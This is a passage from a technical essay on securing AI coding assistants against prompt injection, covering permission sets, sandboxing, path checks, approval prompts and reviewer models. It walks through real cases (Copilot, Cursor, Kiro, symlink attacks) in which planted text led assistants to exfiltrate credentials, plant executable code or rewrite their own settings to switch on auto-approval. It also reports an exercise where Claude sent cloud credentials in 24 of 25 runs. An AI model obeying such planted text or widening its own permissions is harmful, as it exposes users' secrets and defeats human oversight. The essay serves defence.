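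If the assistant can read the whole home directory, the attacker can gain much more. Home directories often contain credentials for cloud services and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The attacker could use these from another machine long after the session ends. The attacker would not need to know where the user kept them, because the assistant can search for them. In tests reported in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, an assistant told to find cloud credentials began by scanning the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory because the first search was inefficient. Willison (2026) endorses advice not to expose home directories, SSH keys or cloud credentials to coding assistants.

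If the assistant has no web access but can write in the workspace, except to files that a program executes, the model could delete documents or, if the billing program reads its rates from a data file, change what customers pay. It could also copy the planted instruction into a project instruction file for a later session, so the attack could continue after someone had cleaned up the README. Christodorescu and colleagues report a similar attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which planted text got into the app's stored memories and the app then kept sending the user's conversations to an attacker's server.

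The most dangerous set of permissions lets the assistant write to files that other programs execute. The planted text could cause the model to add code to billing.py that runs when the user next starts the program. That code would normally have all the permissions of the user's account, including network access, even if the assistant had no web tool.

| Permissions | Secrecy | Integrity | Code execution | Persistence |
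|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No new loss | Wrong answers | None | None after the conversation |
| Reading the workspace | Files enter the conversation but do not reach the attacker | Wrong answers | None | None after the conversation |
| Reading the workspace, web requests | Workspace files can reach the attacker | Wrong answers, and changes on sites that accept the requests | None on the user's computer | Stolen passwords work until someone changes them |
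| Reading the home directory, web requests | Keys and personal files can reach the attacker | Changes to any account the keys open | On other computers that accept the keys | Stolen keys work until someone replaces them |
| Writing workspace files that no program executes | No loss from writing alone | Changed or deleted data and documents | None directly | Changes remain, and planted text can affect later sessions |
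| Writing files that other programs execute | Anything those programs can read and send | Anything those programs can change | When a program runs the file | The code can run again each time |

The table shows why "read-only" is a misleading description of an assistant that has web access. It also shows why least privilege is hard to apply in programming. An assistant that could not write to executable files would be much safer, but it could not change the rate in `invoice()`, because billing.py is one. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* found that attacks could succeed even when the assistant had no terminal, by putting system calls into source code that developers would later run themselves.

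### Why a low success rate is not enough

The best current models follow planted text only rarely, but an assistant may encounter many attacks. If each exposure has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At 1% per exposure and 500 exposures, this gives 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The chance passes one half at the 69th exposure. Lower rates help, but the risk still builds up:

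| Chance per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 500 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

An exposure here means the model reads a text containing an attack, so ordinary files do not count. A company with 50 programmers would reach 500 exposures if each programmer's assistant encountered ten attacks. To keep the chance that at least one attack succeeds at 1%, the success rate per attack would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

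Real exposures are seldom independent. If one planted text reaches 500 copies of the same assistant, it may work on most of them or on none. The chance of at least one success would then be lower than the formula gives, but a success could affect hundreds of users. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure could have a higher chance of success than the formula gives.

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". Christodorescu and colleagues make the same argument about a monitor that denies forbidden actions 99% of the time, since attackers can search for inputs that get through the remaining 1%. Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on R(G). A user might accept that a calculator will almost certainly give a wrong answer at some point in a year, but not that someone will almost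 certainly steal their SSH keys.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Working out R(G) in full is impractical for most assistants, so developers need simpler tests. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use an assistant with all three to steal data, and removing any one prevents the theft. In the billing.py example, the user could keep the private files out of the workspace, withhold the hostile README from the model or turn off web requests.

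A single product can supply all three parts. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind and reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. But no vendor can make that fix for a user who connects one company's file reader to another company's web tool.

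Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and uses three slightly broader properties:

- A: the assistant can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an assistant may have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the assistant. Meta gives an example for each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B reads the web and can access the user's private details, but needs confirmation before booking anything. A research assistant with A and C browses freely in a sandbox that contains no private data. A coding assistant with B and C can change production systems, but receives only data filtered by author.

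The two tests differ when an attack needs no outbound channel. Suppose the assistant can read and write in the workspace but has no web access, and an instruction injected into the README gets it to raise the rate in `quote()`. Customers receive wrong quotes, although no data has left the computer. Without an outbound channel the trifecta is incomplete, so a developer who relied on it alone would miss the danger. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomes Meta's rule because its condition C includes changes of state.

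He then found a gap in the rule. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", but an assistant with A and C can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an assistant without B could change only things that did not matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

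The result for billing.py therefore depends on what counts as sensitive. Meta's diagram includes source code under B, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. This is the right answer, but most coding assistants will also have all three as soon as they read something a stranger wrote. The rule then gives little help in choosing between designs and relies heavily on supervision, even though Meta itself cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning. A developer who did not consider public code sensitive would count only A and C, although a planted change to a public library could harm everyone who installed it.

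Meta also allows an assistant to switch between pairs during a session. It could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. But the web text would still be in its context, and if the assistant could write files, that text could influence a change to billing.py. To prevent this, the harness would have to remove write access too or start a new session without the web text.

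Neither test measures the size of the damage. An assistant with web access completes the trifecta whether it can read a workspace of public files plus one password or a whole home directory, but the home directory gives the attacker far more. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, which is still needed to determine how much data each permission covers.

### How a write becomes execution

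Writing billing.py leads to code execution in an obvious way, because the user runs the program. Other files look more like documents or preferences, but programs act on them automatically:

| File | What acts on it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The code editor or the harness | It stops asking before commands, or starts a program that the settings name |
| Hooks | git or the harness | A script runs after an event such as a commit |
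| Build files and tests | The build program or test runner | Commands or code run when someone builds or tests the project |
| Tool configuration | The harness | It starts the tool servers that the file lists |

The harness may check only the write, which is an ordinary edit to a text file. The execution happens later in another program, or in the harness itself when it reloads its configuration.

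Settings files need particular care because they can contain the assistant's own permissions. If G includes permission to change the file that defines G, the assistant can give itself a larger set G′, so R(G) must include R(G′). If an assistant has to ask before every command but can turn off that requirement, it effectively has unrestricted use of the shell.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes changes to settings and configuration as a common pattern across several products. One flaw in GitHub Copilot could let an attacker execute code on the user's computer. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists it as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces the flaw to Copilot's ability to modify project files, including the editor's settings, without the user's approval.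 *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* explains that text planted in a source file could make Copilot turn on automatic approval for terminal commands, but it lists the flaw as CVE-2025-62222.

Copilot needed write permission for ordinary edits, but it had no separate check for edits that would change its own permissions. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022. An assessment added to the CVE Program record the day after publication listed no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

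An attack using CVE-2025-54135, a flaw in Cursor, could begin outside the project. If the user asked for a summary of an inbox or a public Slack channel, one unread message with hidden instructions could take over the assistant. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* groups this flaw with others that let attackers use settings or configuration files to change an assistant's behaviour or execute code, and cites it as evidence that attackers can get around approval safeguards. To prevent this kind of attack, a harness must control the creation of configuration files as well as edits to them, because a rule that covered only edits would let an assistant create a missing configuration file without approval.

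The third case concerns Kiro, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The details come from a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *August 2026* (2026), so they are less certain than those of the Copilot case. A user approved a request to fetch a web page, and hidden instructions on the page led Kiro to rewrite the file that lists its tool servers. Kiro had permission to write to this file and did not ask the user to approve the change. It then reloaded the file automatically and started the attacker's programs. A warning sometimes appeared, but Kiro reloaded the file whatever the user answered. Hyrax reports that AWS had deployed a fix in version 0.11.130 by April 3, 2026, but that the public advisory for CVE-2026-10591 did not appear until July 22.

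Kiro's configuration file was in the user's home directory, so keeping such files outside the workspace is not enough if the write tool can still reach them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar flaw in Amp, an assistant from Sourcegraph, which could add commands to its own list of automatically approved commands. They recommend preventing the assistant from changing security settings and requiring a person to approve any change. The protection must also cover patches that rename another file to a settings file's path, and the harness should not apply new configuration until the user has accepted it.

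### Permissions that change with the task

Fixed permissions tend to be too broad for most tasks because they have to cover every task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. The assistant needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs nothing else on the site. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the assistant no longer needs to write. The harness could clear the context and choose new permissions from the new request alone, but the assistant would lose what it had learned. If the harness kept the context, planted text in it could influence which permissions the harness chose.

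Iyer and Babu propose giving the model a risky tool only when the next steps require it and the necessary authorisation is already in place. An assistant asked to summarise an e-mail would not receive the tool for sending one. The harness would still have to check each call to tools the model already has. The authorisation must come from the user or a trusted check, never from text the model has retrieved.

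On the researchers' own benchmark, this method prevented planted text from triggering the risky tools it targeted, while the assistants could still complete tasks that legitimately required those tools. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. When the researchers let planted text forge an authorisation, the protection failed. The method also does not stop the model from passing harmful arguments to a tool it has legitimately received.

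In the billing.py project, the harness could withhold `replace_text` while the model searched and read the README, then offer it only for billing.py once the user had confirmed that file. The planted text could then no longer cause changes to the settings or build files through that tool. But it would still be in the context when the model wrote its edit, and the permission would cover `quote()` as well as `invoice()`.

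## Confining file tools with path checks and sandboxes

Limiting `replace_text` to billing.py, or to the workspace, works only if the harness can determine which file a path refers to. One file can have many paths, and a path that seems to stay in the workspace may refer to a file outside it. A path check in the harness solves this problem for the file tools. A sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on a process, can also cover the programs an assistant starts.

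### Checking where a path leads

Suppose that the workspace is `/work/app`. The harness first resolves the path to its canonical form, which is the absolute path left after following every symbolic link and every `..` (the parent directory). It then compares the result with the workspace one component at a time, a component being a name between slashes. Finally, it checks the location again as it opens the file, because the file system may have changed in the meantime:

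```python
def open_in_workspace(path, workspace):
    root = Path(workspace).resolve()
    target = (root / path).resolve()       # 1. canonical form
    if not target.is_relative_to(root):    # 2. compare components
        raise PermissionError("Path leads outside the workspace.")
    return open_beneath(root, target.relative_to(root))  # 3. check on opening
```

`open_beneath` stands for an operating-system call, such as `openat2` on Linux, that opens a file only if the path stays below a given directory. Python has no function with that name.

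A common shortcut is to test whether the text of the path begins with `/work/app`. The table compares this test, applied before and after resolving the path, with the component-by-component comparison. The folder `shared` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared`.

| Path in the tool call | Where it leads | Prefix, path as written | Prefix, resolved path | Components, resolved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
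| `/work/app/billing.py` | The same place | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `/work/app-old/billing.py` | The same place | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `/work/app/../payroll.csv` | `/work/payroll.csv` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| `/work/app/shared/rates.csv` | `/srv/shared/rates.csv` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The last three paths lead outside the workspace, and only the comparison by component refuses all of them. `/work/app-old` passes both prefix tests because its first nine characters match the workspace's. Ending the prefix with a slash would block that path, but the last two would still pass if the harness did not resolve them.

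The harness also has to resolve links and `..` in the same order as the operating system. Suppose `/work/app/shared` is a link to a directory directly inside `/srv`. If the harness simply deletes `shared/..` from `/work/app/shared/../keys.txt`, it gets `/work/app/keys.txt`, but the operating system follows the link first and reaches `/srv/keys.txt`. The harness also has to check links when it creates files, because a link can point to a file outside the workspace that does not exist yet, and writing to the link creates that file.

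The third step deals with the gap between check and use. Suppose the harness checks `reports/march.csv` and finds it inside the workspace, but before it opens the file, a script that the model started earlier replaces the `reports` folder with a link to the home directory. The harness then writes to a different file from the one it checked. Repeating the check just before opening would shorten the gap without closing it. With `openat2`, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks each component of the path as part of opening the file, so there is no gap. Where no such call exists, the harness can open the file, look up its location and only then read or change it. It must not open the file in a mode that empties it, because the contents would be lost before the check.

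Resolving a path does not reveal a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file. Git does not store hard links, so a cloned repository cannot contain one, but a program might create one.

### The prefix mistake in Claude Code

Early versions of Claude Code contained the mistake in the second row of the table. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* describes a check in versions below 0.2.111 that matched prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths, so the assistant could access files outside its working directory. An attacker needed untrusted text in the model's context and a directory whose name began with the working directory's name. The second condition is easy to meet because many developers keep an old copy of a project next to the current one.

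Wiz's *CVE-2025-54794* credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate with discovering the vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10 on the current version of the scale and 9.1 on an older one. An assessment attached to the MITRE record listed no known exploitation. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), users with automatic updates received the fix.

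### Symbolic links in 2026

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that six coding assistants could follow a symbolic link out of the workspace. The test repositories contained a link that looked like an ordinary project file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. When the user asked the assistant to follow the setup instructions, it wrote to the sensitive file, which could give an attacker lasting access to the computer.

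| Product | What was missing | Vendor's response by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Approval before the write (the user could only undo it) | Fixed in language server 1.69.0, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Augment | Any approval, for reads or writes | Acknowledged, no fix reported |
| Claude Code | The real destination in the approval prompt | Rejected the report, though later versions warn the user |
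| Cursor | The real destination in the display of changes | Fixed in version 3.0, CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | The real destination in the approval prompt | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Approval before the write | Acknowledged, no fix reported |

These links were in place before the assistant started, so the attacks did not depend on the gap between checking a path and using it. Resolving each path before checking it would have exposed the links. In one test of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the real file, but the approval prompt showed only the link's name.

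Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model, because the user had chosen to trust the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz counters that consent requires accurate information. Wiz's argument seems stronger if the prompt is meant to let users judge individual edits, which they can't do if it names the wrong file. Anthropic's own *How we contain Claude across products* advises developers to resolve symbolic links before validating a path, because a link inside an authorised folder can lead out of it.

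The two companies' accounts of the timing are not quite consistent. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a link warning to the edit and write prompts in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected.

*SymJack* (Utevsky, 2026), a report from the security company Adversa AI, describes a related attack on the command-line assistants Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Antigravity CLI, Cursor's CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and xAI's Grok Build. Planted instructions led the assistant to use a shell command to copy a file to a path that was a link to the assistant's own configuration. Because the copy did not go through the products' file tools, it bypassed those tools' safeguards for sensitive paths. The user approved what looked like copying a video, and the assistant ran the attacker's program after its next restart. On automated build machines that approve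 tool calls themselves, the attack could work without any user.

Anthropic rejected this report too, but version 2.1.129 of Claude Code added warnings for several of the cases. Utevsky considers the fix partial. For a link to an SSH key, for example, the new prompt mentioned the key's folder only in a secondary option. Google declined the report, arguing that users who clone a malicious repository and approve a command are attacking themselves, but it fixed the flaw Wiz had found in Antigravity. Cursor called the report a duplicate of an earlier one, and xAI and GitHub had not replied by May 26.

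Wiz and Adversa sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming results. But AWS and Cursor fixed what Wiz reported and assigned it CVE numbers, which is good evidence that the basic flaw was real.

### Why a file tool's check does not cover a shell

The path check is code inside the file tool, which the harness runs before opening a file when the model calls `replace_text`. If the model instead runs `cp` or a Python script in the shell, the new process opens files directly through the operating system, without the check.

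The harness could check any paths it finds in the command. Utevsky recommends treating `cp`, `mv` and similar commands as writes, with the same checks as the file tools, which would have caught the disguised copy. Checking the command's text would not help with `python report.py`, because the script can build a path while it runs. The security principle of complete mediation requires every access to pass a check. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing a policy only at the level of tool calls can leave gaps.

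Every process has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so limits in the kernel apply to a shell and to any program it starts. They also apply to the file tools if those tools run inside the sandbox. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its tools for reading, editing and writing run outside it with the user's full permissions. To protect SSH keys, for example, the user needs both a sandbox rule that hides them from the shell and a permission rule that blocks the reading tool from opening them, because neither rule restricts both the shell and the tool.

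### How Codex confines a command

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer and write inside the workspace, but it cannot use the internet. On Linux it enforces this with Bubblewrap, a program that starts another program with a restricted view of the system. Simplified from the settings that Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code, the command looks like this:

```
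bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /work/app /work/app \
      --ro-bind /work/app/.git /work/app/.git \
      --unshare-net --unshare-pid \
      python report.py
```

The first line makes the whole disk read-only for the new process. The second makes the workspace writable again. Such a directory is a "writable root" in Codex, and users can add others. The third line protects the project's git folder, where the process could otherwise write scripts that git runs later. `--unshare-net` gives the process its own network, with no outside connection, and `--unshare-pid` hides the computer's other processes from it.

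If `report.py` now tries to change `/work/app-old/billing.py`, the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system". The result is the same if the path contains `..`, passes through a link or is computed by the script, because the kernel applies the limit to the location the path resolves to. It does this during the write, so there is no gap between check and use. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls.

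On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which applies a list of file and network rules to a process. Sandboxing was harder on Windows, and Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI rejected the existing options. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps whose needs are known in advance, whereas Codex may run any program a developer uses. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine without direct access to the user's files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. A third mechanism, integrity levels, would have opened the workspace to every low-integrity program on the computer.

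OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. Windows gives each process a token that identifies whose permissions it has. Codex gives its commands a restricted token, so a write succeeds only if both the account running the command and an identity created for the sandbox have permission. That identity can write in the workspace, except in folders such as `.git` and `.codex`.

The first version could not enforce the ban on network access. It set environment variables that directed network programs to a dead address, but any program that ignored those variables could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them, but an administrator has to approve the setup.

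Some computers cannot enforce every combination of rules. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run the command instead of running it without the sandbox, which is the right choice for a security measure.

Building a sandbox of this kind takes several thousand lines of code, according to Barbaste and colleagues, who found native sandboxes in Codex and Gemini CLI. Claude Code offers one as an option. Hermes and OpenCode are also large programs, but neither has its own operating-system sandbox, so developers' choices explain the absence more than program size does.

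### File limits need network limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. The README example showed the danger of letting an assistant both read private files and use the network. Cutting off the network alone is not enough, because a process that can write anywhere may be able to escape the sandbox by changing a file, and then use the network from outside.

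By default, Codex lets commands read most of the disk, so the ban on network access is the main thing that stops an attacker from stealing the user's keys. Users can choose a stricter profile that denies reads outside the workspace, except for system files that common tools need. A profile can also deny access to files that match a pattern, such as `**/*.env`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and it searches only to a depth the user sets, so a secret in a deeper folder would presumably stay readable.

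In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup instructions but included sending the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for text contradicting the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

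### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives programs their own file system and list of processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container with gVisor, a layer that handles many system calls itself and so reduces contact with the host's kernel. The container's files last only for the session.

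A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually a stronger boundary. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, uses one because its users may not be able to judge a shell command. The machine can access the folder the user selected and Claude's configuration folder, but nothing else on the host's disk. Anthropic first ran the whole assistant inside it, then moved the loop between model and tools outside because any startup failure had made Cowork unusable. Code the model writes still runs inside. Companies also found that their security monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

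Containers are also awkward when the project itself uses Docker, the most common container software, or other services on the host, as ptgamr points out in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*. Giving a container control of the host's Docker would largely remove the protection, since Docker can start new containers with access to the host's files. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, considers a virtual machine a far better boundary in this case, though it does not protect other computers that the assistant can log in to.

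### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox that allows writing in the workspace does not protect the files there. A planted instruction could still lead the assistant to raise the rate in `quote()` or delete the tests. Cowork can mount a folder so that Claude can change files but not delete them, which would prevent the deletion but not the rate change.

Data can also leave through a permitted host. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the workspace could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other workspace files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was a permitted host. Anthropic now has a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with the session's own credentials. It also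 recommends treating permission to contact a host as permission to do everything that can be done through it. By that standard, permission to contact a code-sharing site includes permission to publish there.

OpenAI warns that a file written inside the sandbox may later run outside it, as billing.py does when the user starts the program. Running the tests in the sandbox only delays the problem, so a person or another check has to examine the changes before anyone runs the code elsewhere.

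Some tools run outside the sandbox. Codex's permission profiles apply to local commands, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have separate controls. If a connector can send e-mail, blocking the shell's network access will not stop the model from sending a file through the connector.

### Pi's case against a partial sandbox

By design, Pi runs every tool with the permissions of the user who started it and has no built-in sandbox. The reason given in its documentation, as quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, is that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Pi's author, Zechner (2025), dismissed most security measures in other coding assistants as theatre.

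Pi's documentation recommends running the whole program in a container, virtual machine or other sandbox, with only the files and credentials the task needs. It also describes running only the built-in tools in an isolated environment, which gives narrower protection because Pi itself and its other extensions stay outside. Willison has explored a similar arrangement, called an "external sandbox", in which the code an assistant executes runs in a separate environment.

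The worry about false confidence is reasonable, because a user who turns on Claude Code's sandbox could easily assume that it also covers the file-reading tool. Similarly, when an assistant has a shell but no sandbox, a user could assume that the file tools' path checks also cover shell commands.

But this argument works against limits that only look complete, and is much weaker against a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Codex's sandbox leaves several things open, but it stops commands from writing to the home directory or contacting unapproved hosts. Isolation that users have to set up themselves protects only the ones who do it. Users whose projects depend on Docker have a particular reason not to, and many others will probably run Pi directly because that is the default. A built-in sandbox with a clear list of what it does not cover would protect more of them than documentation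 alone.

### The effect on approval prompts

A sandbox can also reduce how often the assistant interrupts the user. Without one, the harness has to request approval for most commands because it can't determine what they will do. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access.

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced approval prompts in its internal use of Claude Code by 84%. It did not describe the method, the number of users or the tasks, so the figure may not apply to other companies. A large reduction is plausible, though, because commands that stay within the sandbox no longer need approval. The figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

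Fewer permission prompts may improve security if users read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. The remaining prompts also matter more, because many of them are requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so one careless approval can let a command run without a sandbox.

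## Deciding which tool calls may run

A sandbox can keep a command out of the home directory, but it can't block a change to the rate in `quote()` when the user wanted it changed in `invoice()` instead. Both edits are writes to billing.py, which has to stay writable. The harness has more information because it receives the tool's name and arguments before anything runs. It can then run the call, refuse it or ask the user.

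### Allow, ask and deny

A permission rule consists of an action (allow, ask or deny), the tools it covers and a pattern for their arguments, usually a path or a command. A short set for the billing.py project could look like this, where "read" includes searching and listing:

```
allow  read          /work/app/**
ask    write         /work/app/**
deny   read, write   **/settings.local, **/.env, **/*.key
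deny   write         **/.git/**, **/.vscode/**
```

Several rules can match the same call, so the harness needs a way to choose between them. The safest is to apply the strictest one and to refuse any call that matches no rule:

```python
def decide(call, rules):
    actions = {rule.action for rule in rules if rule.matches(call)}
    for action in ("deny", "ask", "allow"):
        if action in actions:
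            return action
    return "deny"
```

| Tool call | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read `billing.py` | Allow | Runs |
| Edit `billing.py` | Ask | Waits for the user |
| Read `settings.local` | Allow, deny | Refused |
| Edit `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Ask, deny | Refused |
| Read `/work/payroll.csv` | None | Refused |
| Fetch a web page | None | Refused |

The rules have to match resolved paths, or a symbolic link could get around them. The harness also has to leave denied files out of searches. A search of the whole workspace has the path `/work/app`, which the first rule allows, but its results could include a password from `settings.local`. These rules don't apply to `cat settings.local` in a shell, so blocking that command requires a command rule or a sandbox.

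Products resolve conflicts between rules differently. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode applies the last matching rule. The rules above would still work in OpenCode, but if a user moved the first line to the end, the model could read `settings.local`. By default, OpenCode also allows most actions inside the project and asks for approval before accessing paths outside it or reading `.env` files. If a rule denies every use of a tool, OpenCode removes the tool's definition so that the model does not try to call it.

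Mistral Vibe sets each tool's permission to `always`, `ask` or `never`. Its writing tool asks for approval before writing to sensitive files such as `.env`, even in a profile that otherwise approves edits. Users can also add scripts that change a call's arguments. Mistral Vibe runs these scripts before it checks permissions, so they can't change a call after it has been approved.

### Modes, and rules that contain their own tests

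Many users will never write a rule, so products also offer ready-made modes. Gemini CLI has four:

| Mode | Edit to billing.py | Shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Refused until the user approves a plan and leaves the mode | Refused |
| Default | Prompt | Prompt |
| Auto-edit | Runs | Prompt |
| YOLO ("you only live once") | Runs | Runs |

Permission modes are easy to understand but coarse. Auto-edit is convenient for someone who reviews all the changes at the end, but an assistant following planted instructions could alter `quote()` or a build file without asking the user first.

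Google intends YOLO mode for scripts and automated build machines, where nobody is present to answer permission prompts. Hermes has a similar mode but still refuses a short list of commands, such as wiping a disk. Hermes reads the mode setting only at startup, so that a planted instruction cannot switch it on partway through a session.

Codex has more precise rules for commands. Its users write them in Starlark, a small configuration language that resembles Python:

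```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = [["git", "status", "--short"]],
    not_match = [["git", "push"]],
)
```

The rule allows any command that begins with `git status`. The other possible decisions are "prompt" and "forbidden". The last two lines are tests, which Codex checks when it loads the file. If the user shortened the pattern to `["git"]`, the rule would also allow `git push`, and the second test would catch the mistake before any command ran.

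The tests cover only the examples that someone thought of, and a rule about a command's first words cannot control what the program does. For instance, a rule that allows `python -m pytest` lets the model run whatever test files it has just written.

Users also create rules when they answer a prompt with "always allow". OpenCode limits how much these rules cover with a list of about 130 commands, which specifies how many words of each command to keep in the rule. If the user chooses "always allow" for a `git commit` command, the new rule covers `git commit *` but not `git push`. This is much better than approving everything that starts with `git`, although a commit can still run the project's hooks.

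### A second model as reviewer

Rules cannot anticipate every command, and users tire of prompts, so some harnesses have another model review the uncertain cases. Codex calls this reviewer Guardian. When a command would need the user's approval, Codex starts a separate model session and gives it a written policy, the exact planned action and a shortened transcript. Guardian must reply in a fixed JSON format. If it takes too long or its reply is malformed, Codex fails closed, meaning it refuses the command. Repeated rejections in the same turn trigger a circuit breaker.

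Claude Code applies its rules first, then a model-based classifier, and then asks the user. Its background assistants cannot open a dialogue, so it denies any call that would have needed the user's approval. Hermes can use a small reviewer that approves a command, denies it or passes it to the user.

OpenHands has the main model rate the risk of its own calls. This is weak protection by itself, because planted text that leads the model to make a harmful call may also lead it to rate the call as low risk. OpenHands also offers other checks, including ordinary software that looks for dangerous patterns such as downloading a file and executing it. It can use the highest risk rating from any check, and it treats a check that crashes as a high-risk rating.

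Failing closed protects against a broken reviewer, but not against one that reaches the wrong conclusion. Guardian's transcript may contain the same planted text that misled the main model. A reviewer that received only the user's request and the proposed call would be harder to influence, but it would have less information about why the call was necessary. Barbaste and colleagues compared how these reviewers work but did not measure how often they make mistakes, so their study does not show how much safety a reviewer adds.

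### What an approval prompt has to show

Consent means little if the user does not know what the call will do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that a prompt reading "Allow this action?" merely reproduces the original problem. They recommend showing the operation, its destination and arguments, the kind of data involved, the sources that influenced the call and the scope of what the user delegated. The user should also be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the arguments or refuse. For billing.py, such a prompt could be:

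```
Edit /work/app/billing.py, function invoice()?

-    rate = 0.20
+    rate = 0.21

Read since your request: README.md, billing.py
Allow once | Allow edits to billing.py this session | Change | Refuse
```

The path must be the file's real location, not the name of a link. The list of influencing sources is the hardest part to get right because the harness can't determine which text led the model to make the call. It can, however, list what the model has read. If the request was a web upload and the list included a downloaded README, the user would have a reason to look more closely.

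The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code does not by itself show that users are careless. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. The share of harmful calls that users refuse would be a more useful measure. Anthropic also observed a drop in attention, which is better evidence of habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a repeated warning.

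Approval prompts also take time. If an assistant asked 60 times in an afternoon and the user spent ten seconds on each prompt, the user would spend ten minutes reading them and be interrupted 60 times. If the user is away, the assistant stops at the prompt until they return. Asking less often leaves the user more time for each question, but the harness must then select the right calls to ask about.

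Surapani and colleagues propose handling tool calls according to their risk. Low-risk reads would run with narrow permissions and a log, medium-risk operations would go through an automatic check, and a person would approve payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions. They warn that people who get too many requests start to approve them mechanically and to give broad "remember my approval" grants. Mistral Vibe keeps "always allow" grants across sessions, so a permission that made sense for one task may still apply months later, when the model is reading a stranger's code.

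### Five levels of least privilege

A rule such as "ask before writing" treats every write to the workspace alike. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a harness can be more exact:

| Level | Question | In the billing.py task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the model see? | Search, read and replace, but no web tool |
| Invocation | Does the current step need this tool? | No edits until the model has found the function |
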